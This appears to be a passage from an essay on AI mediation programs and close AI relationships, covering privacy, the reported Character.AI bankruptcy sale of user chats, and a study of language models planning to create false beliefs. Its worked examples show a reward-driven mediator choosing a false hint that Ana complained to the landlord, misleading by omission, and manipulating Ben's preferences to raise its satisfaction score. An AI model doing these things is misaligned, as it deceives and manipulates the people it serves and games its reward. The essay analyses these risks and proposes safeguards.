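Suppose Ana would accept two guest nights a week if Ben paid at least $20 a month more towards the bills, and Ben would pay up to $60. Any payment in between leaves both better off. If Ana found out Ben's limit, she could hold out for $59 and take nearly all the benefit. The program could reveal the limit without stating it. If it suggested $55 after talking privately with Ben, Ana could guess he would pay about that much.

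Fears and loyalties stay sensitive longer than a bargaining limit does. If Chloe admitted that she supports Ana only because she fears losing her room, Ana could use this against her in every later dispute. In private conversations, people also describe others who never agreed to take part, as when Ana complains about Ben's friends.

Street (2024) warned in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* that a system that responds with apparent empathy may lead people to reveal too much, and called for research to test this prediction. Kentucky has since made a similar allegation in court against Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters. The state's complaint alleges that the technology gets users to divulge "their most private thoughts and emotions", as quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*.

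### The sale of Character.AI

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell all or most of its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The sale covered users' chats, including conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It also covered risk scores that the company had given to users it had flagged.

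Character.AI's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company argued that the policy still allowed it to transfer user chats in its bankruptcy sale (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The contract, signed on 16 November, required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The attorneys general objected that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*).

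The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder, which offered more than $32 million, would keep the service running. It said the buyer needed the records so that users could keep their characters and chat histories. It added that no data from users under 18 would be transferred and that the buyer was committed to high privacy standards. Rijo had found no such commitment by the buyer in the November contract. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

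Many users probably want to keep their chats, which is a good reason to transfer the records but not to let the buyer refuse deletion requests. Character.AI is not a mediation service, but a mediation company that went bankrupt could face the same pressure to sell its information about users.

### Choosing a message for its effect

A mediator that can forecast how people will respond can also choose messages to manipulate them. Suppose Ben is undecided about a guest curfew, and the program makes these forecasts:

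| Message | Chance that Ben accepts |
|---|---|
| Repeat the offer | 45% |
| Explain that Ana gets up at five | 60% |
| Hint, falsely, that Ana has complained to the landlord | 85% |

If the developers reward the program only for agreements, it will choose the lie. The forecasting works the same way whether the program is helping Ben or manipulating him, so the developers have to limit the messages it can send and the goals it can pursue.

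Banning false statements would not be enough to prevent manipulation. If its model of Ben indicates that he is worried about his lease, the program could truthfully mention that landlords sometimes evict noisy tenants. Street points out that people can hardly notice, let alone challenge, what a system leaves out.

The American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications* explains that, under an American Bar Association opinion, lawyers who act as mediators must not make statements they know to be false, incomplete or exaggerated. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* adds that advocates may exaggerate a little in negotiations, but mediators may not, because people rely on their neutrality. The rule depends on what the mediator knows, and a mediator who passes on a program's message may not know that it is misleading.

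### Can language models plan to change a belief?

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether language models can give someone a particular belief through actions alone. The model directs characters and objects around a set of rooms. For example, to make a character called Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, it can let him see the machine there, send him out and then move it. Harder tasks involve beliefs about another character's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

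Six models each attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. The researchers also turned every task into a story with questions about what the characters believed. The table shows how often four of the models succeeded on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
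| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Three of the four models were much better at describing beliefs than at producing them, like the agents in EnactToM's simulated house. GPT-5 was about equally good at both and was the only model to outperform people. Newer models have since replaced all four and can probably do more.

Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But people showed the same pattern, and creating a false belief is harder because it requires hiding something. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would choose to deceive. The researchers also assigned every goal, and the characters always went where the model sent them, whereas a real person might refuse.

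A mediator who moves between people in separate rooms has similar control over what each of them learns, and when. If a program told Ben about Ana's offer but not the condition attached to it, he could form a false belief even though everything the program told him was true.

### Changing what a person wants

A program can also raise its score by changing the preferences that determine the score. Suppose the developers reward it according to how satisfied Ben is at the end of the month, on a scale of 0 to 10. He would currently rate three guest nights a week at 8 and one at 3. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Ana agrees to three, and he otherwise gets one, the program scores an average of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 by negotiating. If it instead persuades Ben that his friends are tiresome, and he then rates one night at 7, it scores 7, even though he would originally have rated that outcome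 at 3.

The developers could remove this incentive by always using Ben's original ratings, but the program would then get no credit if he learned about Ana's early starts and sincerely decided that one night was fair. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that people begin with fixed positions, and "you begin to see a change" if mediation is working. An agent that treated people's first demands as permanent would reinforce positions it should help them reconsider.

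One possible test is whether Ben would still endorse the change after learning exactly what the program did and why. This would rule out a secret campaign against his friends but allow an honest explanation of Ana's needs. The test would be hard to apply during training, because someone has to tell Ben everything, and by then he may defend his new opinion out of habit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved limits for such changing preferences, which suggest that no simple scoring rule will solve the problem.

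A program can cause such changes without planning to. Street warned that training on users' ratings could favour answers that please people now over ones that serve their long-term goals, and Cheng and colleagues' results on flattery support that worry.

### Safeguards and their evidence

Informed consent lets people stay out of a process they distrust, but the Character.AI case shows that consent given to one company may not bind the next. People may also not check what a program does in their name, and few Habermolt users corrected what their agents wrote. Employees may not feel free to opt out if their employer chose the tool.

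Showing both sides the same information would stop either from having an advantage. In the highway dispute, both sides could see and change the questions, which shows that this is practical. But a program can't share all the mediator's information, because Ana would then see Ben's $60 limit. It could instead show both of them how it works, which facts it uses and who pays for it. No experiment described here has tested whether such disclosure makes agreements fairer.

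Limiting a mediation program's memory helps protect privacy, since a company can't sell records it has deleted. But a program with no memory can't detect that Ben has broken the same promise three times. One compromise would be to keep the signed agreement and delete the private conversations, though this would also delete the evidence if Ben later said that the program had misled him.

Human review is the safeguard that dispute services have most clearly adopted, but people also miss things. One mediator ran a 30-minute session that seemed to go well, and learned only from a later message that the husband considered his wife verbally abusive. A reviewer reading a transcript would probably have missed it too. To catch the kind of deception in Slater and colleagues' test, a reviewer would need to compare what the program told each person with the information it had but left out.

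### Standards for close relationships

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that the right way to behave depends on the relationship. Some people now have long and intimate relationships with AI systems, and Street points out that these lack things that help keep human relationships safe, including a surrounding community, shared experiences and social norms. For example, a chatbot character labelled "therapist" may not have a human therapist's professional duty of confidentiality. This is a good reason to write standards for these relationships instead of assuming that those for friends or therapists will apply. The standards might require that conversations stay confidential if the service is sold, or forbid an AI companion to use someone's affection to keep them from leaving.

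One objection to new rules is that existing law may already cover the worst conduct. In a statement that Constantin quotes, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the kind of behaviour at issue in the Character.AI sale illegal under federal and state law. If the courts agree, enforcement may be more urgent than new rules. Strict limits on closeness could also harm people who benefit from it. Street lists care for the elderly, education and psychological support as possible uses for empathetic systems.

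Existing rules help less with conflicts of interest. Suppose Ana has talked to an AI companion every night for a year, mostly about Ben, and it offers to mediate between them. It has a great deal of information about her, and only her account of every argument. Most people would expect a human friend in that position to decline to mediate.
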